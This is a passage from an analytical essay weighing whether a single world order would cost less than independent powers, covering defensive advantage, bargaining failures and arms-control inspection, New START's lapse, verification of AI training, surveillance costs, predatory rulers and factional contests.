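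A power that did this would become less productive. Rivals that cared only about growth would then pull ahead, and selection would reappear among the powers. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control the process.

### How far strong defense helps

Bostrom expects a power that falls behind to become marginal, die out or abandon its policies, and his conclusion depends on this. But if its territory is safe, it may only become small relative to other powers.

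The shield model supports this as long as rivals want a profit, because deterring a neighbor takes no more resources after it grows 7.4 times larger. But with k at 1,000, holding a fanatic bent on destruction to a 1% chance of success takes about 10% of a power's resources if the two are equally rich and 73% if the fanatic is 7.4 times richer.

Even with secure borders, powers can also compete for unclaimed space. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says that selection for agents obsessed with grabbing stars could continue even if nobody used violence and whoever took a star kept it forever. He adds that the obsession might not help much, citing Carl Shulman's argument that settlers with other aims can grab stars first and pursue those aims once they are safe. The share of space that obsessive agents end up with therefore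 depends on how much faster they expand than these patient settlers.

Rivalry also continues inside each power, which Assadi treats as a separate problem. Shields on the border don't stop firms, sects or families from competing for position within it. A power that is safe from outsiders can tax or restrain these groups without losing territory, even if this makes it less productive, but it must keep taxing or restraining them for as long as it lasts. Territory can also change hands peacefully. A family that sells a thousandth of its remaining land every year to pay for its pleasures will have half of it left after about 700 years, and the buyers will tend to be those who save the most. A rule against selling land would prevent this if each generation kept it.

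Finally, defenses don't stop ideas from spreading. A power might copy a faster-growing neighbor out of envy or ambition, because its citizens have been won over, or out of fear that its defenses won't hold. A real defensive advantage would remove that fear only if the power trusted it.

Assadi notes that competition can change what the competitors want. If this happens before defenses become strong, the people who are finally free to choose will choose according to the changed values. In the growth example, the slower lineage would be left with 45% of the territory if borders became safe after 100 years, and 12% if they became safe after 1,000 years.

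### How bad such a world would be

Carlsmith is unsure that a world of power-maximizing agents would be worthless. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be extremely intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that can model and reflect on itself is conscious, such a world would have plenty of consciousness. He is more doubtful about pleasure. He also doubts that beauty follows from function, since missiles aren't very beautiful, and that agents with a useful habit of cooperation would extend it to the weak. But competition might produce a changing variety of life, like an ecosystem, whereas a universe of paperclips would be the same everywhere. He suggests that people might feel about such a world roughly as they feel about nature now, which varies from person to person.

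He still would not let competition run, because he thinks it plausible enough that the result would be terrible, perhaps with a great deal of suffering. He believes the best futures would need limits on agents of this kind.

The size of the loss depends heavily on this judgment. Suppose the territory fills up when the faster of the two lineages is 7.4 times larger than the other. If the faster lineage's resources are worth nothing, selection makes the world worth 76% less than one of the same size in which the lineages had kept equal halves. The loss is 25% if those resources are worth half as much as the slower lineage's, and 4% if they are worth nine-tenths as much. Even the 4% loss is four times the 1% of resources that two equal, patient powers would spend on arms when the defender's advantage is 100.

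## Agreements and inspection in place of weapons

Rivals who agreed to stop arming could share what they now waste on weapons. In the guns-or-butter model with a decisiveness of 1, two equal rivals would each have twice as much if they disarmed and still divided the output evenly. Even rivals who dislike each other could want this, and a treaty could split the saving unequally and still leave both better off.

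Such treaties are rare, and most states today arm without any agreed limits. If powers in a mature civilization had the same trouble agreeing, they might keep paying for arms that none of them wanted.

### Why rivals might fail to agree

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states with $100 to divide. Each can instead pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each state, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon asks what could stop them from agreeing on one.

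One obstacle to agreement is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to bluff. If both feel sure of winning, each expects $80 from war, and no split of $100 can give them both that much. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how good the Japanese army was. Saying so would have achieved little, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it.

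The other obstacle is that a state may be unable to commit to a bargain. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time. Attacking is then worth $45 to each side, so only splits that give each side between $45 and $55 will last. If the first attacker wins 75% of the time, attacking is worth $55 to each side, and no split can last. A defender's advantage allows a wider range of splits. If attackers win only 30% of the time, any split that gives each side more than $10 will last.

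Shifts in power cause similar trouble. Suppose the two states divide $100 every year, and one of them has a 50% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance from next year on. Its rival can promise to keep sharing evenly, but next year it will be strong enough to demand about $80. Even if the declining state got the whole $100 this year, it would collect $160 over four years, compared with an average of $180 from fighting now.

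Fearon also considers disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but doubts that many disputes are like that. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems too.

Strong defense and mature technology would ease the commitment problems, since surprise attacks would fail and no invention could suddenly change the balance of power. Private information would remain a problem, because a power with mature technology could still hide how much it had built.

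### How soon cheating has to come to light

Rivals who will deal with each other for a long time have a reason to keep their promises, since cheating now can lose them the benefits of cooperation later. Fearon points out that this incentive fails for two gunslingers, because one who is shot in the back can't punish the other. Where defense dominates, a betrayed power survives and can respond.

A simple model, offered here as an illustration rather than a published result, shows how fast the response must be. Suppose an agreement saves each side s a year. A cheater gains a further g a year until the other side finds out, L years later, and the agreement ends for good. Each side values next year's gains at D times this year's. Keeping the agreement forever is worth s/(1 − D), and cheating is worth (s + g)(1 − Dᴸ)/(1 − D). So the agreement holds when

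g(1 − Dᴸ) ≤ sDᴸ.

The table gives the largest yearly temptation, g, that an agreement can withstand.

| Years until detection (L) | D = 0.99 | D = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99s | 999s |
| 10 | 9.5s | 99s |
| 100 | 0.58s | 9.5s |
| 1,000 | 0.00004s | 0.58s |

At D = 0.99, a cheater who went undetected for ten years would have to gain almost ten times what the agreement saves to come out ahead. If it went undetected for a century, a gain of little more than half the saving would be enough. Parties that are ten times as patient can take about ten times as long to catch each other cheating.

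Inspections can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. If inspectors have a chance q of catching the cheater each year, the condition becomes g ≤ sDq/(1 − D). At D = 0.99, a 10% chance a year deters any cheating that gains less than 9.9 times the saving.

L runs until the cheater loses the saving, which may be long after someone notices the cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, complains that Washington usually avoids calling out violations for fear of harming the negotiations, and keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If inspectors catch a cheater in the first year and its rival then does nothing for nine years, L is 10, and better sensors wouldn't shorten the nine-year delay.

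### Inspection that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that two rivals often can't disarm by opening their bases to each other, because inspectors who could expose cheating would also learn too much.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm and another may watch it. The first state can accept inspection or leave its rival to rely on spies and satellites. For a deal to work, inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack or to arm more effectively. Suppose a 60% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If inspectors can reach 70% before their knowledge becomes dangerous, any level from 60% to 70% will support a deal. If their knowledge becomes dangerous at 50%, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both states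 can arm.

Iraq is one of three cases that illustrate the conflict between inspection and a government's security. In the 1990s, the same Iraqi office hid the country's weapons programs and protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed access to that office while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Saddam blocked the inspections that threatened his own safety, and Washington took this as a sign that he still had forbidden weapons. He no longer had any, but the United States led an invasion in 2003.

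Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. The great powers were still able to limit battleships without inspections, because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide.

In the 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on medium-range missiles, but then realized it couldn't accept this because Soviet inspectors would have seen American secrets. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower checks, including a sensor at one factory that could identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the details of other missiles.

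According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. Inspection problems did not necessarily cause all of that spending, because other things also stand in the way of agreements, including what states want from the talks. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), lists disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival as aims that states pursue at the same time. Trachtenberg, in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), thinks that rivals can't reach any meaningful agreement when one defends the existing order and the other tries to overturn it. Coe and Vaynman answer that hostile aims don't matter if cheating is certain to be detected immediately, and that even enemies save money. That seems right as long as the enemy values the savings.

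### Whether strong defense removes the obstacle

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection doesn't change how either side would fare in a conflict, they can always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. A world with strong defenses might seem to meet this condition, because if an attacker would fail even with a complete map of its target, the target can safely hand over the map.

The model of two patient powers gives a rough estimate of how much agreements and inspection could save. With a defender's advantage k of 100, each power spends about 1% of its resources on arms, because its rival might put a full year's resources into one attack. Suppose an agreement limits each side's possible attack to a tenth of that, and inspectors would spot a larger force in time for the other side to rebuild its defenses. Each side then needs only about 0.1%. If the inspectors also learn things that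 weaken the defense, and k falls to 50, each side needs about 0.2%, still a fifth of the original share. The saving disappears only if inspection reduces k to 10 or below, a loss of at least nine-tenths of the defender's advantage.

How much inspection could weaken a defense depends on where the defender's advantage comes from. Distance, warning time and thick shields work just as well when the enemy knows about them, but some of the defenses Wiblin recommends rely on concealment. A hidden force for retaliation is useless once the other side knows where it is. Inspection is less of a threat to habitats that keep changing course, because a report from ten light-years away is ten years out of date when it arrives, as long as the inspector doesn't also learn how the habitats choose their next course.

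Powers could therefore open their factories, shields and warning systems to inspectors, and either keep the retaliatory force out of the agreement or let inspectors count it without locating it. Less is also at stake when defense is strong, since the deal above saves each side only 0.9% of its resources.

### What inspection costs

Coe and Vaynman describe monitoring budgets as typically negligible next to the cost of arming, and rough figures from existing institutions support this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spends somewhat under $200 million a year from its regular budget on checking that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. The organization that monitors for nuclear tests spends about $130 million a year. It has about 300 stations, which detect tremors and sample the air for radioactive particles. The two sums together equal about 0.3% of what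 the United States spends on its nuclear forces and about 0.01% of the world's military spending.

The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have no nuclear weapons, so a fairer comparison for its budget is the cost of the weapons those countries would otherwise have built. Outside estimates put the yearly cost of Pakistan's or Israel's nuclear weapons at around $1 billion. If inspections keep even one country from building a force of that size, they save about five times what they cost.

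Inspection also depends on spending that doesn't appear in any inspectorate's budget, such as the spy satellites behind the superpowers' agreements of the 1970s. The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence of all kinds. It would need much of this even without treaties, so only a small part is a cost of inspection, though that part is probably more than the IAEA's whole budget.

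These institutions also have an easier job than inspectors of a star system would, because uranium plants are large and slow, and an underground explosion sends seismic waves through the whole planet. A power that wanted to rule out hidden weapons among a star's comets would face the enormous search described earlier. An agreement helps by letting it watch the neighbor's launch sites and shipyards instead, which takes far fewer inspectors than searching every place where something launched from them might have landed.

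### Limits that nobody inspects

No treaty now limits the strategic nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. The last one, New START, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that its inspections, up to 18 a year by each country, stopped during the pandemic in 2020. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then disrupted them further, so both countries relied mostly on their own intelligence.

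The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits in place if Washington did the same. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), the Americans said they wanted a better agreement that included China. China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and it wants them to make deep cuts before it accepts any limit.

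On November 19, 2026, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes that Russia and the United States still carry out some of the measures they agreed on during the Cold War to avoid accidents and misunderstandings.

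It also suggests that all three could voluntarily stay below 700 deployed launchers, a number China is unlikely to exceed anyway. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this could work without inspectors because satellites can count silos and bombers. Satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile, so a limit on warheads would require inspections on site.

Inspections under New START broke down because of the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine. The United States and Russia had already agreed on what inspectors could see, so the conflict between openness and security cannot fully explain the breakdown. A permanent peace would need agreements that survive many such interruptions.

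### Proving one fact and nothing else

If inspection is dangerous because inspectors learn more than the answer they came for, better methods could give them only that answer. In *Security without dystopia* (2024), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes a general version of this, which he calls structured transparency. It uses systems that control who gets which information and for what purpose. States could use these systems to give each other reliable assurances about their forces and their compliance with agreements, while keeping everything else private.

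States would benefit from being able to prove that their forces can defend but not attack. In the earlier example based on Jervis's argument, a $100 build-up leads to $200 of total spending because each side responds to the other. If the first state could prove that its $100 had bought only shields, the neighbor would have no reason to respond, and the total would stay at $100. The proof would have to show that the shields couldn't be turned into weapons, since a laser that deflects projectiles might also burn a nearby habitat.

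In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described how an inspector could confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it is built. The inspector sends neutrons through the warhead into a bank of detectors. Before the test, the warhead's owner secretly loads each detector with the count needed to bring a genuine warhead's reading to a fixed total. If 300 neutrons would get through at some spot, the owner loads that detector with 700 to make 1,000. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about the same total, which reveals nothing about its design, while a fake leaves a pattern of differing totals. The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors goes with the test warhead and which with a reference warhead taken from a deployed missile, so an owner who loaded false counts would probably get caught. Goldston, Glaser and others later tested the idea in a laboratory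 with metal cubes in place of warheads.

Researchers are looking for similar methods to check agreements on artificial intelligence. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check compliance with rules on training very large AI models, which takes thousands of specialized chips. Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would later check a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the fingerprints matched an honest record of permitted training. Sampling makes these inspections feasible. If 1% of a country's chips had taken part in a forbidden project, a random sample of 500 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them.

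The method requires inspectors to know where the chips are, and a smuggled chip is much easier to hide than a battleship. As developers learn to train models with less computation, a forbidden project will also need fewer chips. Rules against owning a certain model would be even harder to check, because a finished model is a file that anyone can copy. Governments haven't come close to agreeing on such inspections or rules. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said only that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

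AI systems might also do the inspecting. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could see everything and report only whether a state was complying, which in principle removes the conflict between openness and security. In practice, each side worries that the third party is biased or that spies have joined it, as the CIA reportedly did with the inspectors in Iraq. A machine could be a better third party. Two powers could build it together, let it examine the secret sites, receive a yes or no on compliance, and then destroy it and its memory. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people with private data use machine-learning models similarly. Each side would still have to be sure that the machine runs the agreed program, that the other hasn't hidden a way to fool it, and that its answer is right.

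Drexler also argues, in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, that rivals might want to agree because the prospect of vastly greater resources reduces the incentive for greed, even though dividing them is still zero-sum. Suppose two powers expect their combined wealth to grow a millionfold, and each values wealth by its logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same. Each could accept half of the future total or gamble on getting all of it, staying at its present level if it loses. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of losing is below 5%. If their wealth were only going to double, it would be worth taking at any chance of losing below 50%. The argument is strongest before a great expansion. It has little force for a power that values every galaxy as much as the last, which would gamble at almost even odds in either case.

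### Distance, hidden stocks and a taste for arms

News of cheating takes ten years to arrive from a star ten light-years away, and the response takes at least another ten to reach the cheater. L is then at least 20 years, and at D = 0.99 an agreement can withstand a temptation of up to 4.5 times the saving. Between the Milky Way and Andromeda, L is 5 million years, and a party that discounted the future by 1% a year would ignore any penalty. To resist a temptation equal to the saving, it could discount by at most about one part in 7 million a year. A civilization that discounted only for a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of dying out could resist a temptation 200 times as large as the saving.

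Powers that far apart also least need an agreement, because they would have such long warning of an attack. Powers at neighboring stars are worse off, because their news of each other is years old and they would have far less warning. Inspectors stationed in the neighbor's system would find violations sooner, but their reports could still travel no faster than light.

The possibility of hidden stocks limits how far disarmament can go. When the United States added up all the plutonium it had made or acquired between 1944 and 2009, its records and its actual stocks differed by 2.4 tonnes, enough for several hundred warheads. The gap comes mostly from measurement errors and waste, and nobody thinks the plutonium was stolen, but an inspector with the same records couldn't have ruled out a secret store of that size.

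A hidden store of warheads matters more as official arsenals shrink. If two powers have 1,000 warheads each and one hides another 50, the cheater has 51% of the total. If both have officially disarmed, the same 50 warheads are 100% of the total. To keep a cheater's share below 55%, each side must openly keep at least 4.5 times as many warheads as the other could hide. It may therefore be realistic to cut arsenals by nine-tenths but not to zero, and the powers would have to pay for the remaining tenth permanently.

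A mature power might not need a hidden stock of weapons, because its factories could perhaps make almost anything at short notice. The same problem defeated limits on aircraft in the 1920s, when the same plants made airliners and bombers. Agreements would then have to cover the factories' instructions as well as their products, or rely on defenses strong enough to hold until the defender caught up.

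All of this assumes that both sides want the saving. Fearon makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, and power-maximizing agents may value arming in the same way. Suppose an agent values a unit of weapons at 80% of a unit of anything else. Giving up its weapons then saves it only a fifth as much, and with ten years until detection, the temptation it can resist falls from 9.5 times the ordinary saving to 1.9 times. If it prefers weapons to everything else, it saves nothing, and its neighbors would have to pay it to disarm. They would pay at most what they save on shields, which shrinks from a large amount to almost nothing as defense gets stronger.

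## What it costs to run a single world order

A singleton would need no treaties with other powers, because no other power would be within reach. It would still have to watch its subjects, put down revolts and stop its officials from abusing their positions. Independent powers do the same inside their own borders, so a singleton's extra running cost is only what it spends on these tasks beyond what separate powers would spend.

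### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a system called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes suspicious scenes to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

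The $140 is a guess about future prices. It equals 40% of the $352 per person that governments now spend on their militaries, and it would be easy to exceed because human review is expensive. If the software flags each person once a month and an officer takes five minutes to check each flag, the checks take an hour per person per year, which requires about 4.6 million full-time officers worldwide. At $20,000 a year each, they add about $11 per person to the cost. If the software flags each person once a day, the world needs about 140 million officers, and their pay alone comes to over $330 per person.

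Bostrom thinks the system could still save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. Governments in the European Union spend about 1.7% of output on public order, including fire services. A system costing 1% of output would have to cut that spending by more than half to pay for itself this way.

Bostrom designed the Panopticon for a world where one person could easily destroy a city. Separate powers would face that danger too, and each would need similar monitoring. He argues that global governance is needed first of all to stop states themselves from using destructive technology, though it would also help if some states refused to monitor their citizens. In a world without such weapons, a singleton could watch shipyards and arms factories instead of people. That might cost closer to the $330 million or so that the two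 nuclear inspectorates together spend each year than to the $1.15 trillion for the Panopticon's tags.

Universal monitoring also has harms that don't appear in a budget. Bostrom mentions that people who believe everything they say is on record may become guarded and conventional, and that the system could help a despot survive a rebellion. He says little about such harms because he considers them widely known. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that anyone looking for new advantages of stronger governance should also look for new disadvantages.

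### Police, courts and guard labor

China is often cited as a state that spends more on controlling its own people than on its army. Its central budget alone can't test that claim, because local governments pay for most Chinese policing. China's Ministry of Finance (2026) reports that the central government spent 1,785 billion yuan on defense in 2025 and 244 billion on public security. MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* notes that the central spending targets exclude local budgets.

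The researcher Adrian Zenz found that China's central and local governments together spent 1,240 billion yuan on domestic security in 2017, about 1.5% of output, and 1,020 billion on defense. The comparison depends on what counts as defense. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* notes that the official military budget leaves out some weapons research and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under military command. SIPRI's estimate of Chinese military spending is about a third higher than the official figure, and a similar correction for 2017 would put military spending slightly above domestic security spending.

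China's 1.5% is close to the European Union's 1.7% and to the roughly 1.6% that the United States spent on police, courts and prisons in 2017. These budgets provide no evidence that tight political control costs much more than ordinary policing, but they exclude the work of neighborhood committees and of censors inside private companies.

Order also depends on people outside the police. Bowles and Jayadev (2004), in *Guard Labor*, count everyone whose role is to enforce claims instead of producing things, including soldiers, police, private guards and workplace supervisors. They also count prisoners and the unemployed, because the threat of prison or of losing a job keeps others in line. By this count, guard labor grew from about 6% of the American labor force in 1890 to 26% in 2002, with supervisors accounting for 16 of the 26 percentage points.

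Most of this would exist under any world order, since factories would still need foremen. The differences between countries are more informative. Guard labor ranged from a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to over a fifth in the United Kingdom and the United States, and it was closely correlated with income inequality across a small group of rich countries. Bowles and Jayadev don't claim that inequality caused the difference, and they suggest that the Swiss may rely more on informal pressure from neighbors. But they argue that people resist inequalities they consider illegitimate, which makes those inequalities costly to maintain.

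If that is right, a singleton's enforcement costs depend heavily on whether people accept its rule. A world state would contain all the inequality between rich and poor countries, which is larger than the inequality inside almost any one of them. Countries already pay border guards and immigration police to enforce some of that inequality, so that part of the cost would not be new.

### Rule by a monopolist

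A ruler who protects people can also rob them. Skaperdas gives the example of Brinks, the company that moves cash in armored trucks. If its guards had no fear of lawsuits and jail, only social norms would stop them from extorting money from their clients. A singleton would have no such fear, because no court stands above it. *State Building in Historical Perspective* (Boix 2014) likewise argues that once the ruler of an early state had a monopoly of force, he had little or no reason to keep his bargain with his subjects.

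*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) models how banditry affects output. Each person chooses between farming and banditry. A farmer divides one unit of effort between working and guarding the harvest, and keeps a share of the harvest equal to the share of effort spent on guarding. A farmer does best by spending half on each, which produces half a unit, of which the farmer keeps a quarter. Half the population become bandits.

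A single ruler can protect farmers more efficiently by hiring guards, but also needs an elite corps to collect taxes and supervise the guards. The table applies the paper's example to 1,000 people. A restrained ruler can take no more from a farmer than a bandit could. A harsh ruler is better at taking, so farmers devote two-thirds of their effort to hiding and guarding what they have.

| Arrangement | Farmers | Total output | Each ordinary person gets | Ruler's profit |
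|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ruler | 500 | 250 | 0.25 | none |
| Restrained ruler, elite corps of 50 | 760 | 380 | 0.25 | 130 |
| Harsh ruler, elite corps of 50 | 855 | 285 | 0.15 | 137 |
| Harsh ruler, elite corps of 200 | 720 | 240 | 0.15 | 92 |
| Many competing lords | about 500 | about 250 | 0.25 | almost none |

A harsh ruler with a small elite corps earns only slightly more than a restrained one, while everyone else loses about 40% of their income. Although harshness gains the ruler little, farmers expect it and guard their harvests, and no promise can reassure them. With a large elite corps, output falls below its level with no ruler.

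The last row shows Konrad and Skaperdas's main result. If anyone can set up as a lord, new lords keep entering until a lord earns no more than a farmer. Everyone then gets 0.25, so total output is back to about 250. Warriors, who fight other lords over land and farmers, use up whatever the better protection had saved. A monopolist doesn't need warriors, and that saving is the simplest economic case for a singleton. In this model, though, the ruler keeps all of it.

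People do best in the model when they govern themselves, but self-governing groups cannot last beside predatory neighbors because they have to spend too much on defense. A single world order would have no neighbors to defend against, so it might be able to govern itself and survive. But it would have a worse free-rider problem, because each person contributes less to common protection as the group grows.

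Better government services may not help the subjects of a predatory ruler. Suppose a new road raises a valley's output from 100 to 120 but also lets tax collectors visit more often, and the tax rate rises from 30% to 50%. The farmers used to keep 70 and now keep 60. *A Model of a Predatory State* (Moselle and Polak, 2001) shows that a predatory state can leave people worse off than banditry or anarchy, even when it provides useful public goods, and that a corrupt state that makes deals with bandits is especially bad.

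In the model in Grossman's *Make us a king*, even a king who cares only about a small elite can make everyone better off, including the would-be predators, if predation would be effective enough without him. Where defense dominates, predation between powers is ineffective, so Grossman's argument is weakest in the kind of world where permanent defense would be the main remaining cost.

Konrad and Skaperdas acknowledge that many modern states also compete in a gentler way, by offering mobile people lower taxes and better services. Bostrom adds that a badly run state may lose people to emigration, fall behind its rivals or copy a more successful neighbor. A singleton would lack these checks unless it deliberately kept a variety of societies within it.

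### Fighting over the center

Factions inside a singleton could compete to control it, and the contest formula applies to them as well as to states. Let c be the share of world output that the winning faction can use for its own purposes. With n equal factions and a decisiveness of m, their struggle uses up

c × m(n − 1)/n

of world output. If the winner could divert 5% of output, and m is 1, two factions would spend 2.5%, exactly what the world now spends on its militaries. Ten factions would spend 4.5%. If a constitution limited the winner to 1% of output, ten factions would spend only 0.9%.

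Rome shows how bad struggles for control of an empire can be. In 193, the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard, murdered one emperor and sold the throne to the highest bidder, who ruled for about two months. Between 235 and 284, Rome had more than twenty emperors, and most of them died violently. The empire had no equal rival for most of its history, but it still fought many expensive civil wars.

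A contest for control of a government can be cheap, as it is in the United States. Candidates and their supporters spent about $16 billion on the 2024 federal elections, or 0.05% of output, and the winners gained influence over a federal budget of 23% of output. If the whole budget were a prize for two equal parties, a model in which they together spend half the prize's value would predict spending of more than 11% of output. Actual spending is far lower because the winners can't keep the budget for themselves, the losers can try again, and the army stays out of it. All three conditions would matter more under a single world order, because a faction that could make its victory permanent would have no outside power to fear.

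Separate powers also have internal struggles. If each has two factions fighting over 5% of its output, they lose the same 2.5% of output as a singleton with two factions. A singleton loses more if it has more factions, or if the prize is larger because no outside power can check the winner.

### Size and unity

Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore, in *The Size of Nations* (2003), explain the size of countries by a trade-off. A large country spreads the cost of defense and other public services over more taxpayers, but has to govern people who want different things. In their simplest model, people are spread evenly along a line, and each country's government sits in its middle. People lose more the farther they are from their government, which stands for distance in taste as well as in space. If each government costs F and the strength of this loss is a, then N equal countries cost

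FN + a/(4N)

in total. The first term rises with the number of countries and the second falls. The cost is lowest when they are equal.

If the best number of countries is ten, they cost 20F in total, where F is the fixed cost of one government. One government for everybody costs 101F, about five times as much. Almost all of the extra cost comes from ruling people who want different things. A singleton can avoid it by handling only security and leaving schools, language and religion to ten local governments. The government at the top adds F, which brings the total to 21F, only 5% more than ten independent countries.

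The top level would also lose some control over the people below it, a problem Oliver Williamson modeled for large firms in 1967. If each official supervises ten others, a hundred national governments would need two levels above them. If 95% of what each level intends survives the step to the next, those two levels lose about 10% of what the top decides. If 99% survives each step, the loss is 2%. Bostrom warns, however, against assuming that a superintelligent machine in charge would be as rigid or as eager to expand its own powers as a large human bureaucracy.

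A common enemy helps hold a large country together. In *Conflict, Defense Spending, and the Number of Nations* (2006), Alesina and Spolaore find that countries are more likely to break up when the risk of war falls. The smaller countries each need their own defenses, which uses up part of the peace dividend. Such breakups would raise the cost of a peaceful pluralistic world, but a singleton would also be harder to hold together because it has no outside enemy.

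Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng argue in *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018) that China faced one severe threat, from the steppe to its north, which favored a single empire. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions and stayed divided. China's emperors could tax less in peacetime than European rulers did, and the population grew faster, but the empire was more fragile when invaders came.

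Imperial China's low taxes are some of the best historical evidence that unity saves resources, but they also left the state with little in reserve against its own people. When the White Lotus rebellion broke out in 1796, the Qing dynasty took eight years to suppress it and spent more than 100 million taels of silver, at least two years' revenue. A single world order would have no outside invaders to fear, but it could still face rebellions like this one.

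A strong defensive advantage makes secession harder to reverse. In the shield model with a defender's advantage k of 100, a province worth V can make its recapture unprofitable by spending V/100 on shields. The singleton therefore has to stop provinces from building shields, or govern well enough that they don't want to leave. A garrison could stop a province from building shields, but one strong enough to hold the province could also lead its revolt.

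### Settlers who run ahead

Distance makes a single order harder to run. Light takes 100,000 years to cross a galaxy like ours, so a central government might wait up to 200,000 years between sending an order to the far side and hearing whether anyone obeyed. It would have to rely on local agents to follow the rules for that long without supervision.

In their 1998 mailing-list exchange, Wei Dai and Hanson discussed how anyone could enforce property rights in unsettled space. Hanson called settlers who slip ahead of the permitted wave "sooners", after the people who sneaked into Oklahoma before its 1889 land run began. He thought the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with the size of their lead. His settlers travel at the fastest speed they can sustain, so a pursuer would have to go faster.

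An invented example shows why the number of ships needed grows exponentially with the sooners' lead. Suppose pursuers fly 10% faster than the sooners, but put so many resources into speed that only half as many ships leave each stop as arrived there. Closing a one-hop lead takes 11 hops, so the pursuers must start with about 2,000 ships for one to catch up. A two-hop lead takes 22 hops and about 4 million ships, and a three-hop lead takes over 8 billion ships.

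Dai suggested that other settlers in the area could do the enforcing, and that everyone could treat the sooners' descendants as outcasts and attack them on sight. Hanson replied that settlers would then have to do the same to every ship that couldn't prove its lawful ancestry. Sooners who stayed ahead of the wave might not care. By the time enforcers discovered a violation and arrived in force, new ships would already have been flying for years.

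Hanson made this estimate informally in an email, but the reasoning is sound as long as pursuers have no better engines than the people they chase. A singleton therefore has to act before anyone gets ahead. While all the shipyards are in one solar system, it can inspect them with few resources. Later it can send its own ships first, at top speed, so that nobody can overtake them. This gives up any resources that a slower expansion would save, but by Sandberg's estimates, direct launches at high speed use only a tiny share of what is available. A singleton might therefore do better to expand quickly than to expand slowly and chase anyone who cheats.

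### Only the difference counts

The table combines some of these figures for a world like today's. The heavy-handed singleton monitors everyone, and ten factions fight over 5% of world output. The light one monitors only factories and shipyards, and its constitution limits what factions can fight over to 1% of output. In each of the separate powers, two factions fight over 1% of output. Both singletons keep an arsenal in reserve to deter any province that secretly rearms, as Bostrom suggests a global institution might. An arsenal the size of America's nuclear forces would cost about 0.1% of world output.

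| Share of output | Separate powers | Heavy-handed singleton | Light singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense against other powers | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Reserve arsenal | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Police, courts and prisons | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Monitoring everyone | 0 | 1.0% | 0 |
| Struggle for the center | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Total | 4.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |

The light singleton saves 2% of output, and the heavy-handed one costs 2.6% more than the separate powers do. The largest single difference between them is the struggle for the center, which depends on how much a winner can take. (The totals leave out races for unclaimed space, selection for power-maximizing agents and any loss from bad rule.)

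The figures in the first row would be smaller in a mature world with strong defenses. In the model of two patient powers, each spends 1% of its resources on arms when k is 100 and 0.1% when k is 1,000. If nothing else in the table changed, the light singleton would cost 0.5% of output less than the separate powers when k is 100, and 0.4% of output more when k is 1,000.

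## Whether the savings justify a single world order

The economic argument for a singleton has three premises:

1. Independent powers use up a share d of their resources on defense and on races that they would mostly rather avoid.
2. A singleton would avoid this waste, at a running cost of o beyond what separate powers already spend on governing themselves.
3. o is smaller than d.

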